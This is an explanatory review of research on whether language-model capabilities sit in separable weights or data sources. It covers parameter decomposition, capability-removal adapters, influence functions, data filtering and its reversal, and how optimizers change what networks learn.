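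A simpler search found a set of just 14 subcomponents. It only required the prediction to survive with the other subcomponents held at their estimated importance, and the set failed completely when the researchers attacked it. They argue in the post that announced the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that such results cast doubt on small subnetworks found by other methods. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues compared had passed a test that used one fixed replacement for everything outside them, so they too may leave out parts that the models use.

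One way to study a larger model is to decompose only the weights that matter for a chosen kind of text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied an earlier method, with random but not adversarial masks, to GPT-2 small and two sentences about athletes. Suppressing one or two directions in the first feed-forward block made the model much less likely to name basketball as Kobe Bryant's sport or golf as Tiger Woods's, and each edit had little effect on the other athlete. After the golf edit, the model still named Tiger Woods when the prompt asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit had not removed the link from sport to athlete.

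Two prompts provide little evidence about what else a direction does. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) found that subcomponents from a decomposition of only two prompts had heavy side effects on other text. They therefore trained on ordinary text at the same time and left in the remainder everything that the target text didn't use. In a 12-layer model, they could then erase the completions of "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", two common lines of Python, with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the *U* directions of two subcomponents, which made the model complete the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", the reverse of normal usage.

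Their most informative test for modularity used CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had studied, they found 1,638 subcomponents for CSS. A model made of these alone diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language tested. On English it mostly predicted "the". The subcomponents could therefore predict CSS without the rest of the model, at least roughly, which is half of what makes a capability detachable.

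The other half is removal, where the separation was much weaker. Many of the 1,638 subcomponents were also active on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't delete them all without harming other abilities. They instead picked out subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely on other text. One was active on the spaces that indent CSS but not on those that indent Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time worsened predictions on CSS and left predictions on the other languages unchanged. The model seems to handle CSS with some parts specific to it and many shared ones, even when the parts don't have to be neurons or heads.

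Two features of the method limit what these counts can show. Subcomponents that always work together on the target text can merge into one. Decomposing the model on just the two Python prompts gave 77 subcomponents, but the full decomposition of the same model used at least 1,708 for those prompts. The method also favours the smallest set of subcomponents that reproduces the output, so it can miss backups. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers that could each do the same copying task, and their decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS results, so deleting every known CSS subcomponent might still leave a working backup.

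### Removing a capability with a low-rank change

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, start from the capability instead of the parts. They argue that a capability corresponds to a few directions in each of many weight matrices, and that a small change along those directions can remove it. They add a LoRA adapter to the attention and feed-forward matrices of a model:

*W*′ = *W* + 8*BA*

*B* has two columns and *A* has two rows, so the change has rank at most two. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 numbers, while the matrix itself has about 4.2 million.

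Each training example has a correct answer and a wrong one, such as "chat" and "chien" for the French word for "cat". The adapter learns to reduce

log *p*(correct answer) − log *p*(wrong answer)

while three penalties limit its effect on general text, the size of its weights and the number of weights it uses. The aim is to bring the difference to zero, so that the model can't tell the answers apart. As written, however, the formula also rewards a negative difference, which means preferring the wrong answer.

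Fu and colleagues first tested five capabilities in Llama-3.2-1B, changing only the ten most important components for each. Accuracy fell by 20 to 43 percentage points. Perplexity on general text stayed within 0.1 of its original 11.1, and the average score on 24 other sets of questions, originally 0.50, never fell below 0.47. They compared this with eight methods that locate important components, adding noise to the components each method found. On sentences like the "Mary and John" example, the noise lowered accuracy by 18 to 38 points but raised perplexity to between 20 and 210. The comparison favours SCALPEL, because only its changes came from training that protected performance on general text. It still shows that a capability can be much easier to suppress selectively with a trained change than by damaging whole components.

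In a larger test, they targeted 24 capabilities one at a time in the version of the model that follows instructions. Its original perplexity was 11.1 and its average score was 49.7%. The table gives some of the results.

| Capability targeted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Average score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 100% | 0% | 11.1 | 51.6% |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.2 | 48.0% |
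| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 11.3 | 46.0% |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.4 | 37.9% |
| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.6 | 41.5% |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.0 | 51.9% |
| Mean of all 24 | 67.5% | 41.6% | 13.9 | 47.2% |

The 0% score on mathematics may not mean that the capability was removed. Fu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. If they used that definition here, a model that had lost its knowledge of arithmetic would score about 50%. To score 0%, it must give the wrong answer the higher probability every time, which may still require knowledge of arithmetic. Individual examples show the same reversal. In one sentence, the model's probability for the right name was 0.31 higher than for the wrong name before the change and 0.22 lower afterwards.

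The moral reasoning result could have an even simpler cause. The task's sample questions include "Is it right to help others?" and "Should you keep promises?", with a choice between "yes" and "no". If "yes" is usually correct, an adapter could produce a score of 19.4% just by making "no" more likely.

The average score is also a coarse measure of side effects. If the model's score on one other ability fell from 50% to zero, the average over 24 would fall by only about two points. A damage matrix would show such a loss, but Fu and colleagues report the average. For common sense, even the average fell by 11.8 points.

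A low-rank change also doesn't show that the capability itself is low-rank. The subcomponents of a parameter decomposition add up to the model's own weights, but an adapter adds new weights, which can override an answer while leaving the mechanism that computes it intact. Fu and colleagues found that rank-two adapters lowered accuracy on common sense by 21 points and rank-eight adapters by only 3, and they take results like this as support for their view that capabilities occupy few dimensions. But a rank-eight adapter can make any change that a rank-two adapter can, so the smaller drop must come from how the training went. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they found may be neither unique nor the fewest possible.

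### Looking for modules with methods that assume them

Parameter decomposition assumes less modularity than SCALPEL, which presupposes that each capability has a removable core. But Bushnaq and colleagues still assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and their loss rewards decompositions in which each token needs few subcomponents. The figure of 205 subcomponents per token is therefore partly a result of that loss.

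The assumption doesn't guarantee success, because the masked model also has to reproduce the original's predictions. If every token needed all of the weights, no sparse decomposition could do this well. A fair test measures how much of the original model's behaviour the masked model preserves. The evidence on this is mixed, with moderate losses under random masks and collapse under a strong attack.

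Tests on toy models with known mechanisms show that the methods can find separate parts where they exist. One such model has 100 separate input features, and decomposing its input matrix recovers one mechanism for each. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the features, they recovered exactly three mechanisms. A test on a network known to have no separate parts would show whether the methods also find parts that don't exist.

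The assumption may fail for capabilities even if it holds for tokens. The subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens are important on more than 96% of tokens, so mathematics, grammar and programming presumably all use them. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping subcomponents that tend to be important together, but they used it rarely and did not tune it carefully. It also can't detect a mechanism whose parts work at different tokens. Nobody has used it to assemble a module for anything as broad as mathematics, and a model of 67 million parameters would have little mathematical ability.

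A commenter on the post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that the method would also have trouble telling apart many circuits in the same layer if they are all in use on every token. Basic grammar, for example, is used in nearly every sentence a model reads. If a decomposition failed to separate grammar from other constantly active abilities, researchers couldn't tell whether these abilities share weights or are just always used together.

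## Tracing abilities to training data

To find out which text gave a model its weights, researchers compare models trained on different data, or estimate how such models would differ. Even a decomposition that describes the weights well can't show which text produced them.

Data is necessary for an ability if a model trained without it doesn't acquire the ability, and sufficient if a model trained only on that data does. None of the 40 parity networks that Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained only on composite examples learned the composite task, so those examples were not sufficient. Even when data is sufficient, a particular model may have learned the ability from other data in its training set.

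In December 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot published *How does GPT obtain its ability?*, a post that tried to trace the abilities of OpenAI's models to their sources. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites it among the early works that linked training on code to better reasoning. But Fu and his co-authors worked outside OpenAI and couldn't retrain GPT without the code, so they couldn't rule out other differences in training as the cause.

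### Leaving out one source at a time

With control over the training, researchers can measure what a source contributes by leaving it out:

effect of source *j* = (loss of the model trained without *j*) − (loss of the model trained on everything)

A positive number means the source helped. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this test to choose data for a family of small reasoning models at Meta. They left out each of seven sources in turn, including the code collection StarCoder, the mathematics collection OpenWebMath, Wikipedia, and FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages. They drew equally from every source and never repeated an example, so that a source's size gave it no advantage. They measured the loss on three test collections covering code, mathematics and general knowledge.

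Leaving out FineWeb-Edu raised the loss most on all three tests. The code and mathematics tests contained no text from FineWeb-Edu, so the models weren't simply being tested on the source left out of their training. Zhao, Chang and colleagues think broad web text acts as "glue" between subjects. A simpler possibility is that explanations of code and mathematics contain a lot of ordinary English, which models learn from the web pages. Wikipedia contributed little to code or mathematics but helped with general knowledge.

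StarCoder helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath helped code, which surprised the researchers because the usual view is that mathematics helps code more than code helps mathematics. Part of this result may come from the mathematics test, which included text from Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical source code. A model that has seen more code should predict such text better even if it is no better at mathematics.

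Leaving out one source at a time can also underestimate the importance of redundant data, just as ablating one attention head at a time underestimates heads whose work other heads can take over. If two sources both contain many worked proofs, a model can learn from either, so removing only one has little effect. Testing every combination of seven sources would reveal this, but it would take 127 training runs instead of eight.

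### Estimating the influence of a single document

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its training set. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example *z* on a query *q* as

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

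The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists how steeply the loss on the training example changes with each weight, and ∇*L*(*q*) does the same for the query. The Hessian *H* describes how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying the training example's gradient by the inverse of *H* gives an estimate of how far the weights would shift without that example. The query's gradient then converts this shift into a change in loss on the query. A positive score means removing the example should make the model worse on the query.

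Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and 100 training examples. Each example has a target value for *w*, and its loss is half the squared distance from that target. If the targets average 2, training sets *w* to 2. For a training example with target 5 and a query with target 4, the gradients are 2 − 5 = −3 and 2 − 4 = −2. The influence is the product of the gradients divided by the curvature, which is 1, so it equals 6. Dividing by the number of examples gives the prediction that removing this one would raise the query's loss by 0.06. Retraining without it would move *w* to about 1.97 and raise the loss by 0.061.

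The estimate is much harder to compute for a language model, because a model with a billion weights has an *H* with 10¹⁸ entries. The simplest approximation ignores curvature and compares the two gradients. Another, TrackStar, estimates the curvature from the way compressed gradients vary together. K-FAC treats the curvature of each layer as a product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this replaces about 280 trillion numbers with 34 million.

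The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The standard corrections change what the formula measures, so it no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out of training. Even an exact measure of that effect would have limits, because random differences between training runs can obscure it, and because a group of documents can matter when no single one does.

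Sindlinger and colleagues therefore checked influence scores against retraining. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any sentences that had a certain property, such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"). If only the first model preferred the correct form, they knew the ability came from those sentences. They then tested whether influence functions picked those sentences out. They used models similar to GPT-2, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and tested four points of grammar and a set of facts such as the capital of Poland. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the property itself, and how often they did varied with the property, the model's size and the approximation.

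A sentence that lacks the property can still deserve a high score. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data and found that models still learned the pattern from related constructions. Dai and colleagues found in 2026 that removing the most influential of such indirect examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. As in the parity experiments, a model can therefore learn something that its training data doesn't contain.

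Indirect evidence may matter even more for reasoning. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, and how Ruis and colleagues then used them to study reasoning. Ruis and colleagues concluded that models learn to reason from procedural knowledge in pretraining data, meaning text that shows how to do something. Their method was less successful at finding the sources of facts. Sindlinger and colleagues report that a document supporting the fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. Chang and colleagues found that a keyword search was better than TrackStar at retrieving documents that state a given fact.

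Zhao, Chang and colleagues used influence scores to estimate how much samples from each source helped with code, mathematics and knowledge, then drew more training text from the sources with higher scores. Models trained on this mixture predicted test material in all three areas better than models trained on an even mixture. The scores are therefore informative about whole sources, though this result doesn't show that they are accurate for any particular document.

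*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) links reasoning to its source by comparing activations instead of gradients. Without a cue, the open model Olmo-3-7B solved 38% of MATH-500, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers inserted the word "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of its answer, it solved 69% to 71%. The activations that followed also became more similar to those for the worked solutions in the model's mid-training data, a selected set used after general pretraining. No pretraining source showed a comparable increase in similarity. Inserting the word later in the answer lowered accuracy to 23% to 30%.

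Similar activations alone wouldn't prove that the mid-training data caused the improvement. But the researchers also edited training data so that an arbitrary phrase gained the effect of an instruction to reason, and the phrase produced comparable accuracy. Particular training examples can therefore create at least the link between a cue and this style of reasoning. The experiment doesn't show where the mathematical knowledge in the answers came from.

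### Does code teach models to reason?

Developers often make code 10% to 30% of the pretraining data, partly because they expect it to improve general reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that code neurons are also used for school mathematics fits this expectation, but training experiments test it more directly. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues gave the best overall results when about a quarter of the data was code, and that performance on tasks that need knowledge fell sharply when code made up more than three-quarters.

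Waheed and colleagues asked which properties of code are responsible. They built two sets of 120,000 instructions with answers, one in ordinary language and one in code, and had GPT-4o-mini write the code answers in ten programming languages. They made altered versions of the code and fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each, in a total of 3,331 experiments. Some alterations affected meaning, such as replacing variable names with placeholders or swapping comments between programs. Others affected structure, such as deleting all spaces or rewriting the program as a numbered list of steps.

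Across 14 starting models, training on code or on an equal mixture of code and language gave the best result on 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding, and on 64% of tasks in language and general knowledge. Two of the four training conditions included code, so one of them would come out best about half the time even if code made no difference. The evidence for a benefit outside mathematics and programming is therefore fairly weak.

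Altering the structure generally did more harm than altering the meaning, especially in mathematics and code. But pseudocode and flowcharts, which Waheed and colleagues counted as structural alterations, often worked as well as the original programs for tasks other than writing code. The numbered list of steps in plain language generally did worst. Code with absurd or misleading comments remained competitive. Models seem to benefit much more from an explicit layout of steps and branches than from a program that runs or is easy for a person to read.

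The models in these experiments had already seen plenty of code before fine-tuning. Zhao, Fang and colleagues instead trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. They separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They removed the standalone programs but kept the mixed text, and increased every other kind of data in proportion to keep the total number of tokens the same.

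As expected, the models trained without standalone code were much worse at programming, but they were better at mathematics, particularly at difficult problems. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the share of mathematics fixed and replaced part of it with more structured mathematical texts. To find these, they trained a simple classifier to recognize the form of code and applied it to their mathematics collection. The table shows the percentage change in score from including standalone code and from adding the structured texts.

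| Test | Effect of standalone code | Effect of structured mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| CMath | −3.0% | −2.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% | +14.5% |
| College Math | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |
| Overall | −14.4% | +17.6% |

The changes seem to be relative to the comparison model's score, so a large percentage change on a hard test may represent few problems. For example, a drop from 10% to 5% correct would be a 50% relative drop.

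The total amount of training data was fixed, so removing code made room for more of everything else. If code made up 20% of the data, the model without it would be trained on 25% more mathematics and 25% more mixed text. The negative effect of code therefore means that a token of standalone code does less for a model's mathematical ability than an average token of the data that replaced it, not necessarily that code damages that ability. Zhao, Fang and colleagues describe their results as the effect of substituting one kind of data for another. They also found the same general pattern in ordinary models of 1 and 5 billion parameters.

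They suggest that earlier studies credited code with gains that partly came from mixed text. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted web-page formats such as HTML and Markdown as code, which contain a lot of ordinary information. This is plausible, but the main comparison doesn't test it, since both models kept the mixed text. A direct test would remove the mixed text and leave the standalone programs. The second experiment supports the idea only indirectly. The structured texts were much longer than typical examples in the MATH collection (2,821 against 531 on the researchers' measure of length) and had more steps, so they may have helped because their solutions were more detailed, rather than because of their layout.

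These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Waheed and colleagues compared code with general instructions, while Zhao, Fang and colleagues compared it with a mixture that included mathematics. Code could help with mathematics more than general instructions do, but less than additional mathematics does. Both studies found that organized steps help, even when they aren't part of a working program. StarCoder, which lowered the loss on mathematical text in the MobileLLM-R1 tests, may have supplied some of the same organization, or just practice with the code in that text.

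Code may also be too broad a category to have a single effect. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, divided Python programs into ten kinds, such as sorting and dynamic programming, and fine-tuned six models on 1,706 examples of each. On one set of mathematics problems, programs that mainly carry out a specification raised Llama-3.1's score by 7.6 percentage points, while dynamic programming lowered it by 2.9. In the smaller Llama-3.2, programs that carry out a specification lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by 1.9. An even mixture of all ten kinds improved average question answering in all six models but improved mathematics in only four. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and some are small enough to be noise.

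*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared pretraining mixtures containing 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code scored higher on some tests of science and social reasoning but lower on physical reasoning, and the direction sometimes differed between tests of the same general ability.

The composition of the training data also affected which parts of a model handled a subject. When Zhao, Fang and colleagues removed standalone code from the data, the router sent programming problems to a noticeably different mixture of experts. Removing mathematics also changed the routing for mathematics problems. These results link an ability's source to its location in the model, but only through routing, which is a poor guide to what the experts contribute.

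### Filtering out a subject

To prevent a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, a developer needs to know which data the ability depends on. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability. They tried to train models that knew little medicine but remained good at everything else, including biology.

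Developers usually filter training data by whole documents, but an article about indoor farming may contain a single phrase about salmonella. To remove medical text, they must either delete the whole article, including its useful text, or leave the phrase in. Even short fragments can affect what a model learns. GPT-2's developers trained it on English web pages, but it picked up some basic French from short quotations in them. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled individual tokens. They used features from a sparse autoencoder to mark medical passages in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels to process the rest. In both versions of their method, the model doesn't learn to predict the medical tokens. One version leaves those tokens in the text for the model to read, and the other replaces them with a placeholder.

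The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the placeholder method, the largest model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change. For any given loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology ability less than filtering documents did.

To express the size of the effect, they calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, it was about 7,000 times less than the filtered model had used. With document filtering, it was about 30 times less. The 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the smallest model in the study. That model used only about 900 times less computing than the largest, if computing grew with the square of model size, as it roughly does when developers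 balance model size and data.

The filtering methods also differ in how much fine-tuning it takes to teach the model medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford measured this by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. For comparison, they took a model that had learned medicine and applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles its internal representation of the subject. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, while the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

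The larger filtered models could still recognize medical text, since a linear probe could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in them as in the unfiltered models. With further training, the model that had seen placeholders also learned to refuse medical questions, and it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. Recognizing a subject therefore takes much less data about it than answering questions on it, perhaps because unfamiliar words are enough to identify the subject. Probes on the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation.

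*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) suggests that filtering a protein model's training data causes a selective loss of ability that is easy to reverse. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, some on all the data and others on data without viral sequences. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, for a total of 4.8% of the sequences.

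Filtering viral proteins out of the training data worsened predictions about those proteins more in larger models. The researchers measured how well each model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results. On viral proteins, the correlation improved by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the improvements were almost identical, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model mostly got worse at those families and not at others. Each family's data seems to have improved the model's predictions mainly for that family.

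The retrovirus family accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in prediction loss in the largest model, perhaps because the unfiltered models were best at that family, so filtering could remove more ability there. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, matching the unfiltered model's predictions of viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than $100 to undo the filtering in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained without certain hazardous material. Both estimates assume that someone already has suitable data.

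When a model quickly relearns what an unlearning method had supposedly removed, much of the knowledge was probably still in its weights. A model trained on filtered data never saw the removed data, so it must learn the subject from the new examples. It can do so quickly because it has already learned how proteins, or sentences, generally work from the rest of its training. The largest protein model recovered after training on less than 0.5% as many tokens as it saw in pretraining. It therefore needed viral data to perform well on viruses, but only a small amount once it had learned from the other data.

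It is less clear whether recovery gets relatively harder as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's study, larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens as a share of pretraining, while in Maiwald and colleagues' study, larger protein models needed more. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data. Researchers also use filtering as the standard of comparison for models with removable modules.

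### Mathematics and programming without general pretraining

Filtering shows what a model loses without certain data. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested whether a narrow kind of data is enough by itself. They trained models with Qwen2.5's architecture, starting from random weights, on about 100 billion tokens of worked answers. Some models trained only on mathematics, using a set of 3.2 million questions, and others only on programming, using 2.6 million. For comparison, they gave the same training to the original Qwen2.5 models, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens of general text and other data, and to models first trained on 10 billion tokens of general text.

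The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. The competition problems come from AIME and HMMT, two difficult contests for school students, and the programming problems come from LiveCodeBench.

| Parameters | General pretraining | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | None | 74.4 | 24.7 | 35.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 10 billion tokens | 70.4 | 18.8 | 29.7 |
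| 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 90.1 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 14 billion | None | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| 14 billion | 10 billion tokens | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| 14 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

The worked answers were therefore enough for much of competition mathematics and programming. General pretraining still helped, but 10 billion tokens of it closed most of the gap in mathematics for the largest model. Because this text wasn't chosen for mathematics or code, Hassid and colleagues suggest that the short pretraining mainly gave the models basic language and a better starting point. The same short pretraining made the smallest model's results worse.

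The new models had no pretraining, but they still learned to read and write English from the long explanations in the answers. Two pretrained models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, had produced those answers. The new models didn't need general text themselves, but DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ had learned from it, so the experiment doesn't show that mathematical ability could arise if no general text were used at any stage.

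An earlier study, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. It compared models with 8 billion parameters, each pretrained on a trillion tokens. One was pretrained only on a general collection, which already included some mathematics and code. For the others, questions with worked answers made up a fifth of the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, the general model averaged 26.6% on tests of mathematics, science, code and following instructions. Doubling its fine-tuning data raised this to 34.0%, but the weakest of the other models reached 37.3% and the strongest 51.0%. After reinforcement learning, the strongest still led the general model by almost 19 points on a somewhat different set of tests.

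Akter and colleagues found that doubling the fine-tuning data didn't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. They conclude that later training can't make up for it, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. The models with early reasoning data had processed about 200 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning, so even with twice the fine-tuning data, the general model had probably seen much less in total. Hassid and colleagues trained for much longer on one subject and tested only that subject, while Akter and colleagues also tested science, where a model needs facts that worked solutions may not contain.

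Training on programming did not produce ability in mathematics, or the reverse. The models trained from random weights on one subject solved none of the problems in the other. More surprisingly, the fully pretrained models solved at most 0.1% of MATH-500 after training on programming, and at most 0.4% of the programming problems after training on mathematics.

Scores this low probably reflect answer format as well as mathematical ability, though we might expect at least some transfer if mathematics and programming depended on one general reasoning skill. Before the extra training, the pretrained model with 7 billion parameters solved 4.2% of MATH-500 when an answer had to appear in a specified box, and 61.8% when the researchers accepted answers anywhere in the text. A model that has learned to answer every question with a program would score close to zero under the strict rule, whatever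 mathematics it could still do. The programming models may also have forgotten much of their mathematics during 100 billion tokens of programming. Scoring them under the looser rule would help distinguish these explanations, as would briefly retraining them on mathematics to see how quickly they recovered.

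## What optimizers, graders and teacher models leave behind

Training data affects a model only through programs that turn it into changes to the weights. These programs influence what the model learns and how its parts divide the work, but pieces of their code, such as an arithmetic routine from the training library, do not become modules in the model.

### Why no library code enters the weights

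Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a training run by its architecture, its data, an objective that measures performance, and a learning rule. In its simplest form, the rule is

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48.

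A software framework such as PyTorch does this arithmetic on graphics chips. It multiplies the matrices and works backwards through the calculation to find every weight's gradient. The optimizer then changes the weight from 0.50 to 0.48. The model stores only the new value, not the code that computed it.

A saved model is mostly tables of numbers, called weights, with a few settings such as the number of layers. Any framework that can do the same calculations can load the weights, so a developer can train a model in PyTorch and run it in JAX or a small C++ program, though the outputs may differ slightly because of rounding. One common way of saving PyTorch models can also store Python instructions that run when someone opens the file, which is a known security risk. Removing these instructions doesn't change the weights.

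Many models learned to write PyTorch code from programs in their training text. A model trained on the same text using a different framework could learn to write PyTorch code just as well.

### Tools that run beside the model

A deployed system can contain ordinary software modules. When a chatbot uses a code interpreter, the model writes a program, the interpreter runs it, and the system adds the result to the text the model reads next. A developer can disconnect the interpreter without changing the model's weights. This can remove the system's ability to multiply long numbers exactly, even though that ability was never a module of the model.

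The model still has to learn when to use a tool and what to do with the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. The model's share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven sets of questions, rose from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%. The skill of using the search tool was in the model's weights, although the tool itself remained separate software.

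A tokenizer also runs alongside the model, but developers can't simply replace it. The weights depend on how it numbers tokens, so a different tokenizer would turn the model's input into nonsense.

### Optimizers can reach different solutions

The loss of a neural network has many low points, and Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argued in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (July 2025) that different optimizers can therefore produce networks with different properties. If a loss had only one lowest point, every optimizer that works would end there, and the choice would affect only the speed of training. The architecture limits which functions a network can compute, and the optimizer further limits which of those functions training can reach.

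For example, suppose a model has two weights that must satisfy *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, and both start at 0. Gradient descent moves *w*₂ twice as far as *w*₁, because *w*₂ has twice the effect, and stops at (1, 2). The optimizer Adam rescales the step for each weight separately. A simplified form of it moves both weights equally and stops at about (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, but for a new input that uses only *w*₁, the model trained with gradient descent outputs 1 and the one trained with simplified Adam outputs about 1.67.

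Pascanu and colleagues studied how the choice of optimizer affects forgetting. Gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others were staying still. If two weights could each correct the same error, both move, and together they overshoot. The optimizer Shampoo also estimates how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, which should avoid some of this wasted movement. The researchers trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with gradient descent or AdamW, a standard version of Adam. The Shampoo networks' activity also varied along fewer directions.

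They call such representations more "localized", but they did not test whether each task used a small, identifiable set of neurons. They describe their examples as similar to thought experiments, and they concede that changing how a model's weights are parameterized might achieve whatever a change of optimizer can.

The choice of optimizer measurably affects language models too. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that activations are much sparser in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, and that a model forgets less in fine-tuning if developers use the same optimizer as in pretraining. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) found that the optimizer alone changed how many more directions the feed-forward blocks of a 160-million-parameter GPT-2 model used as the blocks grew wider. Studies that choose neurons by their activity, as Armstrong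 and colleagues did, might therefore get different results for two models that differ only in their optimizer.

### Learning features together or one by one

Muon has become popular because it trains networks quickly, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 model. It treats the update to each weight matrix as a sum of separate directions and gives them all the same strength:

*G* = *USV*ᵀ becomes *UV*ᵀ

*U* and *V* contain the directions, and *S* contains their strengths. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first, while Muon moves equally far along both.

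*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, March 2026) analysed what this does to learning. In simplified networks, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest, and a pattern of strength *s* takes time proportional to 1/*s*. A simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same rate, so each takes time proportional to √*s*. For patterns of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one, while Muon takes twice as long to learn the stronger one.

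Learning one pattern at a time can make a network more likely to reuse what it already has. One experiment used a small network with seven input channels and seven output channels, all sharing one hidden layer. Each input channel had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, but the correct output for a number was always the same. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output channel pairs. When trained with gradient descent, the network also gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairs, and its hidden layer used about four dimensions, the minimum for the task. When trained with simplified Muon, it learned the 14 pairs but did poorly on the rest.

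They found something similar in a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. It had to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The training data included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards and of 1 and 3 backwards, but not 2 backwards. The model handled the missing step almost as well as 2 forwards when trained with gradient descent, but badly when trained with Muon. The model trained with gradient descent relied mainly on one head, while the one trained with Muon used both more evenly.

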